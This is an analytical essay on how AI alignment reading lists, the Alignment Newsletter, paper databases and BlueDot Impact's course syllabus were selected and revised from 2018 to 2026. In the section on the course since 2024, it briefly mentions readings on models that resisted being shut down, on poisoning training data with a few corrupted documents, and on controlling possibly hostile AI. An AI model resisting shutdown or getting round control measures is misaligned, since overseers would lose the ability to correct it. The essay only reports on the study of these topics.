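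The same team has explained more of its choices on LessWrong. The library there gives a line or two on why a reader might want each of its top recommendations, as in LessWrong's *How can we think better on purpose?*. LessWrong also reviews individual posts each year and publishes the rankings, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* includes interpretability work that is missing from the Alignment Forum's introductions. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* explains how the team made a sequence from Yudkowsky's old wiki articles. Staff picked about 20 pages that they found engaging and valuable, then ordered them by their own taste and feedback from paid test readers. They may have chosen the Alignment Forum's sequences in much the same way, but they have not said so.

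### Endorsement or neglect

An unchanged list could mean that the staff still think these are the best sequences, or that nobody maintains the page. The evidence is clearest for the forum's other list, in its FAQ. In 2021 the staff recommended four sequences to beginners there: the three from the launch and Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, which supplied the general argument that the others had left out. They also updated the authors' affiliations, so somebody had reviewed the list by then and decided to keep it.

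Readers later objected in the comments. One had found the FAQ in late 2021 and taken it literally, starting with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top. The reader found it a confusing introduction to alignment and for a while knew of nothing important beyond the four texts. This is one person's experience, but it is a rare first-hand account of a recommendation determining what someone reads and in what order, as the models of copying assume. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability and that Christiano's work had moved well beyond amplification.

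Neglect is much the better explanation for this list. Nobody in the exchange defended it. Someone who could edit the page agreed that it needed changing and offered to use almost any replacement paragraph a reader sent in. Another person had been meaning to update it and mentioned a year and a half of good new work, which probably dates the exchange to early 2023. In November 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended the same four sequences. It still placed Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, although he had taken a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

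It is harder to tell whether the staff neglected the library page. Two of its three newest entries are about language models, which suggests that the staff were paying attention in early 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. If they added those entries around then, they would have seen the 2018 sequences and chosen to keep them, which is mild evidence that they still endorsed them at that point. The case for neglect is stronger after that, because the same people let the FAQ go out of date. Carlsmith's essays weaken that case slightly, because their presence in the LessWrong library means that somebody was still adding sequences there in 2024 or later. The staff may have stopped thinking about the forum's list in particular, or decided that newcomers now had better places to go.

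Other people on the same platform have maintained a separate guide, LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials*. Users can edit it, and did so as recently as November 2025. A November 2023 revision, recorded on the AI Alignment Forum, recommends an interactive set of questions and answers, the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A commenter on the FAQ had asked for a link to those courses, some of which assign parts of the forum's sequences.

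Others still recommend the list, even though the forum has neglected it. *Self-study*, a directory of courses and reading lists for people learning AI safety on their own, had 24 entries in May 2026, with the forum's curated sequences listed first. The entry mentions Ngo and Christiano but not the age of the material, and the directory's compilers put it under technical alignment rather than with the introductions. They may have read the sequences and thought them worth recommending, or they may have trusted the word "curated". A newcomer who finds the list through the directory will probably take it as the current view of both the compilers and the forum's staff, but the staff may not have reconsidered it since 2023.

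## Newsletter summaries and paper databases, and the rules behind their selection

Rohin Shah twice explained how papers got into the Alignment Newsletter, and the people who built databases of alignment papers also wrote down their criteria. Readers can therefore work out whose research the newsletter and each database were likely to miss. The Alignment Forum's staff, by contrast, never published a rule for choosing sequences.

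### The Alignment Newsletter

The newsletter began at CHAI, where someone at a seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to the others. Shah, who was already collecting and summarising papers, offered to do the job alone. The newsletter circulated internally for almost two months before the first public issue went out on 9 April 2018.

Entries usually had a summary of a paper or post, followed by a separate opinion, which could add a lot. An issue from November 2021, for example, covered a paper on training AI agents to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with people. Researchers usually trained such agents alongside a model of a human player, which requires recordings of people playing. The paper's agent instead practised with a varied group of AI players, including earlier versions of those players, and scored higher with people than agents trained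 the usual way. Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, treated this as one case of a much larger choice between training a system on the exact task developers care about and training it on something broader, then directing it to the task, as they do with language models. Someone who learned of the paper from the newsletter might well remember it as evidence about how to build general AI.

Shah thought of the weekly email as a by-product. The main product was a public spreadsheet of alignment papers with summaries and opinions, and the email told people what was new in it. Shah suggested searching the spreadsheet before reading any new paper, or when reviewing the literature on a topic.

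The newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year and 2,443 after almost three. At the time of the first count, Shah estimated that the field had 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers, so most subscribers must have been other people. Shah looked up 25 random subscribers. Three were students, six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and five were hard to trace. One reader estimated that about 1,000 people in the effective altruism movement were considering a career in AI safety, which would account for the total, but Shah would have guessed only 100 to 200. It is therefore unclear how many newcomers read the newsletter. Shah wrote it mainly for specialists and assumed they knew the jargon.

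In 2019, each issue of the newsletter took 15 to 20 hours to produce, and Shah did about 15 hours of that work. Dan Hendrycks, who covered robustness and uncertainty, and Richard Ngo, who had volunteered in September 2018, did the rest. Ngo later compiled the first AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, after practice at summarising the field's papers for other people. The newsletter could plausibly have influenced the course through him, though he and Shah could also have chosen the same texts because each independently thought well of them.

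Over time, readers relied more on the summaries. In 2019 just over half of subscribers opened a typical issue, and 10–15% clicked on a link. By 2021, 39% opened it and 4% clicked. The number of people opening an issue had risen from about 450 to 950, while the number clicking on a link had stayed at roughly 100. Shah suggested that people clicked less because the summaries had become longer and explained more, which reduced the need to read the original, and because each issue had fewer items to click on. Only about one in ten of those who opened an issue in 2021 clicked through to a source, though some readers will have found the papers by another route.

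### What Shah chose and left out

Shah first had to come across a paper, and found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a website for browsing new preprints. By 2019 Twitter and the preprint site were working badly, and Shah asked readers for alternatives. Deciding whether to include an item took about five minutes, much less time than reading and summarising it.

Selection also depended on whether Shah understood the paper. In the one-year review, Shah admitted to often leaving out good work on agent foundations because it was hard to follow. Readers who relied on the newsletter would therefore have seen less of that agenda than those who relied on the Alignment Forum's curated sequences, although the same small community produced both.

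By 2021 Shah's own views had more influence on what the newsletter covered. Two years earlier, the worry had been that there would soon be too much to summarise. The field did produce more, but the newsletter covered fewer articles per issue because Shah had become surer about what alignment researchers needed to know. Shah said this meant choosing articles partly by how far they agreed with Shah's own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably choose quite a different set. This made the newsletter a worse overview of the field, though Shah still thought it was a fairly good one.

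Shah therefore warned readers not to treat inclusion as a judgement of quality. The selection was biased towards Shah's own views, which might be wrong, and it favoured work that other researchers would benefit from hearing about. Steady progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, might matter a great deal to the world without offering an idea that people elsewhere in the field needed to know. The warning is sensible, but readers had little other guidance. A student who saw one paper among the highlights and could not find another would naturally conclude that the first was better.

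Shah also kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter and put it in a private version for CHAI. Shah expected that talking to the researchers behind a paper would improve a low opinion of it about nine times in ten, and did not want to alienate people or attack a weak version of their views. These are good reasons for caution, but public criticism can break a cascade, and newsletter readers got Shah's reasons for liking a paper more reliably than the reasons for disliking one.

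### Shah's worry about cascades

Shah thought that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, and saw a risk that researchers might all adopt a belief from it, then become too confident because everyone else seemed to share it. On balance Shah was not very worried, because each issue contained so much that few readers would remember any particular idea. Only a large claim repeated over many issues could spread this way. The clearest candidate was Shah's opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but that picture still seemed common among researchers after a year of the newsletter.

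A reader replied that the risk was very low, because the newsletter labelled its opinions as Shah's, which reminded people that they could disagree, and because people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. As a remedy, the reader suggested that two contributors write separate opinions on the same paper. Shah agreed that the field's alertness helped but was not confident that it was enough, since many people accept what a journalist writes even though they know a journalist wrote it. Shah worried mainly that researchers would accept claims too easily outside their own area.

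In Shah's example, the newsletter did not overturn an established position in a year. The example is weaker evidence about new topics, on which readers had no prior opinion. The lack of public disagreement is also hard to interpret. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, people commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. Shah's best guess was that readers learned things they had not known and immediately agreed with them. Readers would do this if the opinions were right, but also in the early stages of a cascade.

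Copied mistakes would be better evidence, because anyone who repeated a summary's error in a later post must have relied on the summary or on someone who had. Researchers could also compare how closely readers agree with the newsletter about papers inside and outside their specialities. A cascade of the kind Shah feared would produce much closer agreement about the unfamiliar papers. The worry would be weaker if readers disagreed with Shah about equally often on both, or could give reasons for their opinions that were not in the newsletter.

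### A database organised around institutions

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They intended the database to help donors assess research organisations and to provide a base for later surveys of the field.

A work had to be motivated by concern about transformative AI, contain something substantial on safety, address other researchers, and pass a low threshold of seriousness that any paper on the preprint server arXiv would meet. The threshold was higher for blog posts, and the compilers accepted only those that had become notable in the community. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, but the compilers left it out if they thought it would have been written without any concern about the subject.

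The compilers tried to be comprehensive only for formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety, including CHAI, DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI. About 360 items fell into this group, and another 570 or so were older, less formal or from elsewhere.

A machine-learning researcher pointed out that this biased the database against people outside the 17 organisations. The database included AugMix, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others on making image classifiers more robust. It left out another 2019 robustness paper with the same first author, even though that paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped that year's list. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The researcher thought this bias probably hurt junior PhD students most.

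Riedel agreed that the coverage was unfair to unaffiliated researchers. The compilers found papers by writing to organisations and going through review articles, and had no efficient way to track individuals. They had tried following citations and checking personal web pages, but found too few new papers for the time it took. Riedel denied that the database favoured large organisations, saying that small ones were better at answering emails.

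The requirement about motivation was hard to apply because neither compiler was an expert in the technical work, so they could not always tell whether a paper on a general topic was a step towards making transformative AI safe. The commenter suspected that the compilers were using affiliation as a clue. Riedel added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, along with most of DeepMind's papers on similar topics, as too focused on near-term systems. Riedel conceded that a similar paper from MIRI would probably have qualified more easily, because its authors would have spelled out the connection to transformative AI.

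MIRI's apparent output also depends on which formats are counted. By 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only entries for that year were papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. A count of formal papers would make MIRI look almost inactive in 2020, although people working with it began two of the Alignment Forum's curated sequences that year.

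Whether the field appeared to grow or shrink between 2019 and 2020 depended on what the compilers counted. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 to 50. The count fell only from 92 to 82 when they included papers from everywhere else, and it rose when they also added blog posts. They could not explain the drop and advised against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

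Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit, then built AI Safety Papers, a website that searched the database and displayed the newsletter's summaries beside the papers. Shah believed that the site contained every article the newsletter had covered up to the end of 2020, and suggested using it instead of searching the spreadsheet. One person who tried the site liked the summaries because commentary on individual papers was hard to find elsewhere. Another planned to recommend it to newcomers but thought they would need a page telling them where to start. The site therefore brought Shah's choices and interpretations to people who may never have subscribed to the newsletter, and a paper that appeared in both had not received two independent recommendations.

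### Larks's reviews for donors

From 2016 to 2021, someone writing under the name Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research to help people decide where to donate. Larks had a background in institutional investing and compared what each organisation had produced with its budget, much as a securities analyst would assess companies.

The 2021 review is mostly organised by institution, like Riedel and Deibel's database. Larks thought that individual donors would find it hard to fund individual researchers, and worried that backing people instead of organisations would favour good talkers and friends of the donor. Organising by institution is reasonable in a guide for donors, but it makes the reviews a poor guide to work by independent researchers. The reviews also understate the output of large academic groups, because Larks could cover everything from an organisation that published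 one report but only a sample of CHAI's work.

Larks's preferences were explicit too. In the 2021 review, Larks gave little credit to work on unemployment, algorithmic bias or other near-term harms, and was sceptical of attempts to win over politicians or the public. Larks also acknowledged that, for a non-expert, essays were easier to assess than technical papers, but considered the technical papers much more valuable. Shah found work on agent foundations hard to assess, so often left it out.

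Larks also advised newcomers on what to read. People new to the idea of existential risk from AI could start with a news article by Kelsey Piper or a more technical piece by Ngo. Those who already wanted to do research could choose from four overviews, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Larks included none of the Alignment Forum's three founding sequences, so two of the field's more prominent guides recommended different texts to beginners in the same year.

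In the reviews, Larks explained the reasons for each assessment but took the unusual step of putting the final decision about where to donate in a simple cipher, and urged readers to reach their own conclusion before decoding it. Seeing the reasons first makes readers less likely to copy the decision and start a cascade.

But Larks, like Shah, mostly kept quiet about bad research. Larks acknowledged the drawback of this in the 2021 review, having several times seen respected people praise work that seemed clearly pointless, and having learned only by chance that others thought poorly of work Larks admired. A weak paper can keep its reputation for a long time if the people who notice its flaws mention them only to friends.

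Larks stopped after the 2021 review, later explaining that it had become a huge and somewhat painful amount of work and that it was never clear how many people it helped. Some donors said they had used it, though, occasionally years afterwards.

### Counting forum posts as well as papers

A database of formal papers misses much of what alignment researchers write. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers regarded the Alignment Forum as their main place for sharing work. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected forum posts as well as preprints for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), partly because the scattering of research across different media made the field hard for young researchers to enter.

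They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Output was very uneven, as in most fields. Most people had written a few pieces, but six had more than 60 each across the forum and arXiv. Totals that high are easier to reach with posts than with papers, so they partly measure how often someone posts. Shah's newsletter alone would account for more than 170 posts if the count included every issue.

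Kirchner and colleagues also saw an apparent fall in preprints in recent years. They traced it to a fault in their data and corrected the published dataset. Riedel and Deibel's unexplained drop may have had a different cause, but both cases are reasons not to assume that a trend in a database reflects a trend in the field.

To find the subfields, they used an algorithm that grouped texts without being told the categories beforehand. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists the five groups that resulted:

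- agent alignment, on systems trained to take complex actions
- foundational work, on theoretical frameworks
- tool alignment, on systems that are not agents, such as classifiers and text generators
- AI governance
- value alignment, on learning human preferences

The 2024 paper puts both interpretability and scalable oversight under tool alignment. Newcomers normally meet these as separate agendas with different routes to safety, so the paper's five groups divide the field differently from most introductions. Neither division is neutral. Even the paper's algorithm could group only what the team had collected, and people had to name the groups afterwards.

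The dataset has outlasted most of these projects. *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) describes a group of software engineers who set out to make it searchable that autumn because the volume of new research had become daunting for newcomers to the field.

### After the newsletter

Issue 171 of the newsletter came out in January 2022, and issue 172 followed more than five months later, on 5 July. In it, Shah apologised for the gap, citing a lack of time and saying that writing the newsletter had become a bit tiring. Shah intended to resume but would not promise a weekly schedule. Issue 173, on 21 July, was the last, and it was still the newest episode of *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* in 2026.

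Larks had already stopped by then, and AI Safety Papers still had no data from after December 2020, so three of the main guides to new research lapsed just before the field's output rose sharply. A tracker published in 2026 used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. It classed 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety, and 999 from 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Nobody could summarise that many papers at Shah's pace, and language models have taken over much of the sorting.

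The closest equivalent to the newsletter among the new tools is a website that a developer built with a small grant from BlueDot Impact. Each day a language model selects new arXiv preprints relevant to AI safety, sorts them into ten areas and condenses each abstract into a sentence or two. A weekly email lists the top ten by significance and novelty. The developer acknowledges that the model includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. The site covers far more papers than Shah did, but a condensed abstract mostly repeats what the paper's authors thought important. Shah considered the opinions in the newsletter its key feature because they came from someone outside the project.

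The recommended readings have a different balance of topics from the papers in the conference tracker, which BlueDot Impact also funded. Of the 2,328 safety papers the tracker found between 2019 and 2026, 657 (28%) were on interpretability and 27 (about 1%) were on agent foundations. Among the curated sequences on the Alignment Forum's library page, those on agent foundations outnumber those on interpretability by three to one. Much of this gap comes from where people publish, since conferences do not accept forum posts.

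The tracker also shows that a database organised around safety institutions, like Riedel and Deibel's, would now miss most of the field's conference papers, not only those by the occasional PhD student. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall.

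Compilers can also find papers through citations, but older lists still influence what they find. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety, first asked Anthropic's model Claude to find as many papers as it could, along with any existing lists, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read and summarised about 3,000 that it was confident were on AI safety.

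Requiring three citations magnifies differences between research communities. Suppose two papers each have 30 references. If each reference in the first has a 10% chance of being to one of the original 350, that paper has about a 59% chance of citing at least three. If the chance per reference is only 2% for the second, because it draws on a different literature, its chance of citing at least three is about 2%. A fivefold difference in citation habits thus produces a 27-fold difference in the chance of inclusion. Real references are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but an agenda that earlier lists neglected would still be at a large disadvantage.

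Corm acknowledges that the database is biased towards the papers it started from and under-represents blog posts and anything else not on arXiv. By the time of a later update, Corm was working on adding posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, starting from a version of the alignment research dataset that volunteers now maintain.

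## The introductory course syllabus compared across its versions, 2021 to 2026

A new core reading in AGI Safety Fundamentals usually has to replace an old one, unlike a new entry in a database. Comparing versions of the syllabus therefore shows which readings its compilers thought they could drop. Since 2021 they have replaced nearly all the texts but kept many of the topics.

### From a reading group to an online course

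Before the course existed, Bernardi ran a casual reading group in Cambridge on technical AI safety papers. Many people came, could not follow the discussion and did not return, and the experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, began working on a curriculum with Richard Ngo. As Bernardi remembers it, they only wanted an onboarding course for the reading group.

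A couple of groups in Cambridge tried the course first. Erwan was preparing a larger round there when the pandemic began, so he opened applications online instead and received 230 from across the world. Bernardi calls this the second round, apparently counting the Cambridge trial as the first. In 2021 a participant wrote of joining "the first round this year", but the accounts contain too few dates to establish whether this was the same round or a later one. The most recent round as of November 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

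Ngo chose the readings he thought would have most helped his past self. He used existing texts, partly because he had no time to write many new ones and partly because the format came from other courses run by effective altruism groups at universities. The founder of RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course, had tried to create all the teaching material from scratch. The founder was perplexed that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing material.

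This made the course much easier to produce, but it also meant that Ngo could only assign what somebody had already written. In late 2021 he made an essay from Shah's *Value Learning* sequence optional. The essay is about whether people will build AI systems that pursue goals at all. A former participant objected that the remaining core readings for that week took such goals for granted. Before the course, this person had assumed that any superintelligent system must pursue a goal, and had learned otherwise only from the readings. Ngo agreed that the question mattered but was not happy with any of the texts on it. In response to the comment, he settled on part of Joe Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* and made it a core reading. A year later, Carlsmith's report was optional too.

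### The syllabus under Ngo

The November 2021 version had an optional introduction to machine learning, seven weeks with 28 core readings in total, and a final project. The first three weeks covered what advanced AI might be like and why it could be dangerous, and the next two covered training AI systems with human help. The sixth week covered interpretability and agent foundations, as two attempts to change how people do AI research, and the seventh covered governance.

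Five people were the first-named authors of 13 of the 28 readings. Paul Christiano had four, Evan Hubinger had three, and Nick Bostrom, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares had two each. At least four readings came from sequences that the Alignment Forum had curated, including two from *Risks from Learned Optimization* and one from *Embedded Agency*. A newcomer who consulted both the forum and the course would have seen some of the same texts in each, and could easily have taken the overlap for independent agreement.

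Ngo revised the syllabus repeatedly during 2022, and an archived copy of that year's last version is still online. It has 35 core readings, counting a choice of one text from three as a single reading. Nineteen of the 28 core readings from November 2021 were still core. At least seven of the other nine had become optional, including all three by Hubinger.

The new texts often treated the same ideas more experimentally. Two of Hubinger's readings, for example, were about how a system trained with the right reward might still learn the wrong goal. Ngo replaced the first, which had no observed example, with a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, who had produced this failure in simple reinforcement-learning agents. One agent was trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it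 to the end.

Interpretability grew from two readings to five and got its own week. Agent foundations now shared the last week with governance and careers, and its estimated reading time fell from 55 minutes to between 25 and 30, depending on which text a participant chose. Ngo also assigned more of his own writing, with one entry in the main weeks of the 2021 version and four in 2022, two of them sections of the same work. It's hard to tell whether he preferred his own views or had written these pieces to fill gaps he noticed while compiling the syllabus.

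The optional readings were more varied. They included Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, followed directly by Christiano's reply, which MIRI's own collection on the Alignment Forum leaves out. They also included part of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, which the forum's staff never added to their curated list.

BlueDot Impact ran the next round from February to April 2023. Reynolds, who had taken the course in 2021 and led discussion groups in the next two years, describes it in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Scalable oversight now had two weeks, one on splitting tasks into easier parts and one on adversarial methods. In the last week, each group could study either governance, which was the default, or agent foundations. Reynolds preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations. The readings for that option took about 100 minutes, far longer than the 2022 syllabus had required for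 the topic, but groups that chose governance could finish the course without reading anything about agent foundations.

Ngo also compiled Alignment 201, a follow-up for people who had done the introductory readings and taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning. Readers spent five weeks on shared topics, then chose among agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. Ngo warned them not to assume that researchers agreed on whether any research direction was useful. He wrote that alignment research is often more speculative than other fields because it aims to shape the goals of systems that don't yet exist, and he encouraged readers to form their own views.

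The 2022 introductory syllabus gave beginners a weaker form of this advice. It has notes about disagreements over whether agent foundations is relevant to deep learning, and about how little researchers had tested methods for splitting up tasks. But each note applies to a particular week, so a beginner could read them as doubts about two agendas in an otherwise settled field.

### The course since 2024

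BlueDot did not run the alignment course again until March 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. By then the course had dropped agent foundations and gave a whole session to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to make language models follow instructions. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Other sessions covered scalable oversight, interpretability and technical approaches to governance.

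In June 2024, BlueDot Impact added a session on making models resistant to deliberate attacks, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and AI control, which means safely using systems that may be hostile. It did so because researchers were actively working on all three topics and participants had expressed interest in the first two. The staff also acknowledged a practical reason, which was that the addition gave the course eight sessions, like most of BlueDot's others.

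BlueDot Impact made a larger change in 2025. OpenAI had announced its o3 model the previous December, and the model's results in coding, mathematics and reasoning convinced BlueDot that its courses were not comprehensive enough. Its staff interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety and built a new set of courses around "defence in depth", an idea borrowed from nuclear engineering and aviation. A nuclear reactor has several independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent a disaster. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to the changes that AI brings.

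Alignment is one of several techniques in the third of these layers. Students in Ngo's course learned about an alignment problem and then about proposals for solving it, whereas students in the current course learn about a range of safeguards, none of which has to work perfectly. The interviews may have encouraged this change, because they covered strategic questions, such as how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether it would favour attackers or defenders. Answering these questions does not establish which account of the alignment problem is right.

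BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the current course in 2026, has six units. The table compares its core readings with those of the two earlier versions, omitting careers advice and introductions to machine learning. For 2026, it also omits the pages on individual companies' safety practices and an activity called *Break the kill chain*.

| Subject of core readings | November 2021 | Late 2022 | 2026 |
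|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI and why it might be dangerous | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| Overviews of safety research | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learning from human examples or feedback | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Scalable oversight | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Interpretability and related ways of examining models | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Agent foundations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Filtering or poisoning of training data | 0 | 0 | 4 |
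| Evaluations of dangerous behaviour | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI control and filters on models in use | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Threats to society, such as coups and pandemics | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 34 | 37 |

None of the 28 core readings from 2021 is among the 37 core readings in 2026. Christiano's *What failure looks like* remains as an optional text in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard moved from optional in 2022 to core in 2026. Of the agendas still covered, scalable oversight has been cut back the most. In 2022 it had a full week, and Ngo described its methods as among the most prominent in the field. It now has one core reading, an explainer in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, and the unit lists several texts on debate as optional.

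Most of the added subjects are ones a developer can study on existing language models. The first part of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, for instance, covers removing dangerous material from training data and how a small number of corrupted documents can compromise a model. The unit on evaluations includes readings on models that resisted being shut down and on whether ambiguous instructions explain the resistance. Most of these experiments would have been impossible in 2021 because no model was capable enough. The turnover fits Kuhn's account of how textbooks change better than it fits the idea that early choices locked in the canon.

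The authors have changed too. In 2026, Christiano, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Soares are no longer the first author of any core reading, and no individual has replaced them. Organisations are more prominent. Three of the 37 readings are animated videos from the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and at least seven come from leading AI companies, at least five from Anthropic and the others from Google DeepMind. AI companies were already well represented in 2021, when at least seven of the 28 core readings came from OpenAI and DeepMind.

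Readings have also become much shorter. The 27 core readings in 2021 that had a time estimate averaged about 27 minutes, while the 37 readings in 2026 average about 12 minutes by BlueDot's estimates (440 minutes in total). Participants in 2021 read a 45-minute chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and 45 minutes of Hubinger's argument about deceptive systems. A 12-minute explainer can describe an argument of that length but has little room for objections and qualifications, so participants now meet more ideas but have less chance to judge each one in detail.

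The 2026 version has itself changed, so a reference to "the BlueDot syllabus" is ambiguous without a date. Two copies of the course from that year put the units on interpretability and evaluations in opposite orders. A page of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* assigns safety reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026, so staff have revised it since the redesign.

### How BlueDot replaces a reading

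The fullest account of the process is *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* by Adam Jones (2024), then BlueDot's technical AI specialist. Jones writes that participants rate each reading out of five on the course website and can add comments. Staff also interview participants, review recordings of some discussions, and survey everyone they accepted, including people who dropped out.

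The four lowest-rated readings in the March 2024 round had average ratings between 3.7 and 3.9. Staff removed one, an article about the chip company Nvidia, and publicly asked for something better than another, an introduction to interpretability. They looked for replacements for the other two, on trends in computing power and how to get feedback, but kept both because they found nothing that taught the same points better. A text can therefore stay on the syllabus because it is the only one on its subject, even if staff know that readers don't much like it.

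Most of the very low ratings came from people who found a text too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers. Jones took this as a sign that the level was about right. One participant gave most of the rest, and the staff reviewed that person's comments and updated some of BlueDot's own articles in response. They did not act on a complaint that an article was unconvincing, because many other readers had found it convincing.

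This process is good at identifying texts that readers find dull, confusing or badly matched to their level. It is worse at finding mistakes, since a beginner usually cannot tell that a clear and enjoyable explanation is out of date. Participants rated videos higher than other material, so a compiler who followed ratings alone would gradually assign more of them. But in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones treated higher ratings as better only if a reading still taught what the course needed it to teach.

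Facilitators, who lead the discussions and often know more about the field, raised different problems. Some thought the June 2024 course was not clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks, and Jones agreed. One argued that the techniques on the syllabus did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones reported this criticism without answering it directly, but he planned to rewrite the session that explains what alignment is.

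Making a core reading optional has almost the same effect as removing it. Jones found that an optional text rarely had more than 20 recorded readers, although some participants may not have recorded what they read. He concluded that staff should spend most of their effort on core readings. When a version of the course makes readings by critics or on neglected agendas optional, very few participants will read them.

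BlueDot began to write its own texts when it could not find suitable ones, including an introduction to scalable oversight. By the summer of 2024 it was producing much more of its own material. Ngo had succeeded partly because he did not write his own. The current course is closer to the textbook model that Kuhn described in the natural sciences, because newcomers learn about several topics from BlueDot and may never read the researchers who developed them.

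New topics can also stay in the syllabus after a weak start. Participants in June 2024 found AI control the least relevant part of its session. Jones considered dropping it because good introductory texts were scarce and later sessions did not build on it. By 2026 it was the starting point for half a unit, and the core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* included an introduction to it.

### The removal of agent foundations

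The June 2024 course ended with a short note on subjects it had not covered, including agent foundations. BlueDot Impact explained that an eight-week course could not include everything and that most of this one had been about empirical work on the kinds of AI systems that exist today. It also made a case for agent foundations, noting that future systems may use different technology, that the field has no agreed definition of alignment, and that agent foundations is in some ways "the basic science of alignment". It did not explain why it had left out this subject in particular.

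The same note lists several other omitted subjects, two of which have since become core readings: research on how multiple AI systems might interact badly, and the deliberate creation of misaligned models for study. Agent foundations has not returned. A shortage of space can explain why BlueDot left out all these subjects in 2024, but the later choice among them looks like a judgement about which were most useful to participants.

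One critic complained that BlueDot designed the course to send people into empirical machine learning work, especially on alignment teams at AI companies. As evidence, the critic cited the removal of agent foundations and a short version of the unit on why alignment is difficult, in which three of the five readings were about training models with human or AI feedback. The course was the standard recommendation and no alternative was widely known, so the critic thought that people who might have worked on the core difficulties were not reaching them.

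The count is accurate but if anything too low, because *Unit 2* of that BlueDot Impact short course also assigns a video about how OpenAI accidentally trained GPT-2 to produce obscene text. BlueDot later placed the video with its readings on human feedback. But one of the three articles is about the problems with human feedback, so the unit did not present the method as a solution. Its weakness was that it treated alignment as difficult mainly because one current technique is hard to make work. Someone in agent foundations would begin with harder questions, such as what it would mean for a system that can reason about and change itself to keep its original goals.

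On its page for the current course, BlueDot Impact says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course" and calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". It lists AI companies first among the places where the course can lead, followed by fellowships, technical policy work and starting something new. This supports the critic's description of the course's purpose, but it doesn't establish whether the readings change where graduates work. That depends on what they would have done otherwise.

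The best defence of removing agent foundations came from someone who was sorry to see it go and was thinking of creating a course on it. They argued that slow theoretical work has less time to produce results if advanced AI is likely to arrive soon. Most introductory students would also gain little from a single week on the subject, and many would wonder why they had to study it. They thought a separate course could assume more knowledge, leave more time for discussion, and attract people who were likely to do the research.

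The argument about time depends on its forecast, and many people who favour agent foundations doubt that empirical methods will work, no matter how soon advanced AI arrives. The argument about participants is stronger, although Reynolds's group is slight evidence against it, since its members chose agent foundations when given the option in 2023. The optional week was a reasonable compromise. It let interested groups spend 100 minutes on the agenda without imposing it on the rest, and it made everyone aware that the agenda existed. Since 2024, newcomers have had to learn about the agenda from a note at the end of the course or from somewhere else. Critics have responded by building their own courses.

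### Copies and local versions

Many people meet the syllabus through a university or city group that has borrowed it. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, describes the curriculum for its autumn 2025 fellowship as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course, made for ease of access. The last six of its eight weeks have the same topics in the same order as BlueDot's. In the cascade model, TAISI's list adds no new judgement about which texts are best, but because TAISI discloses the copying, anyone who reads the page knows to count the two lists as one.

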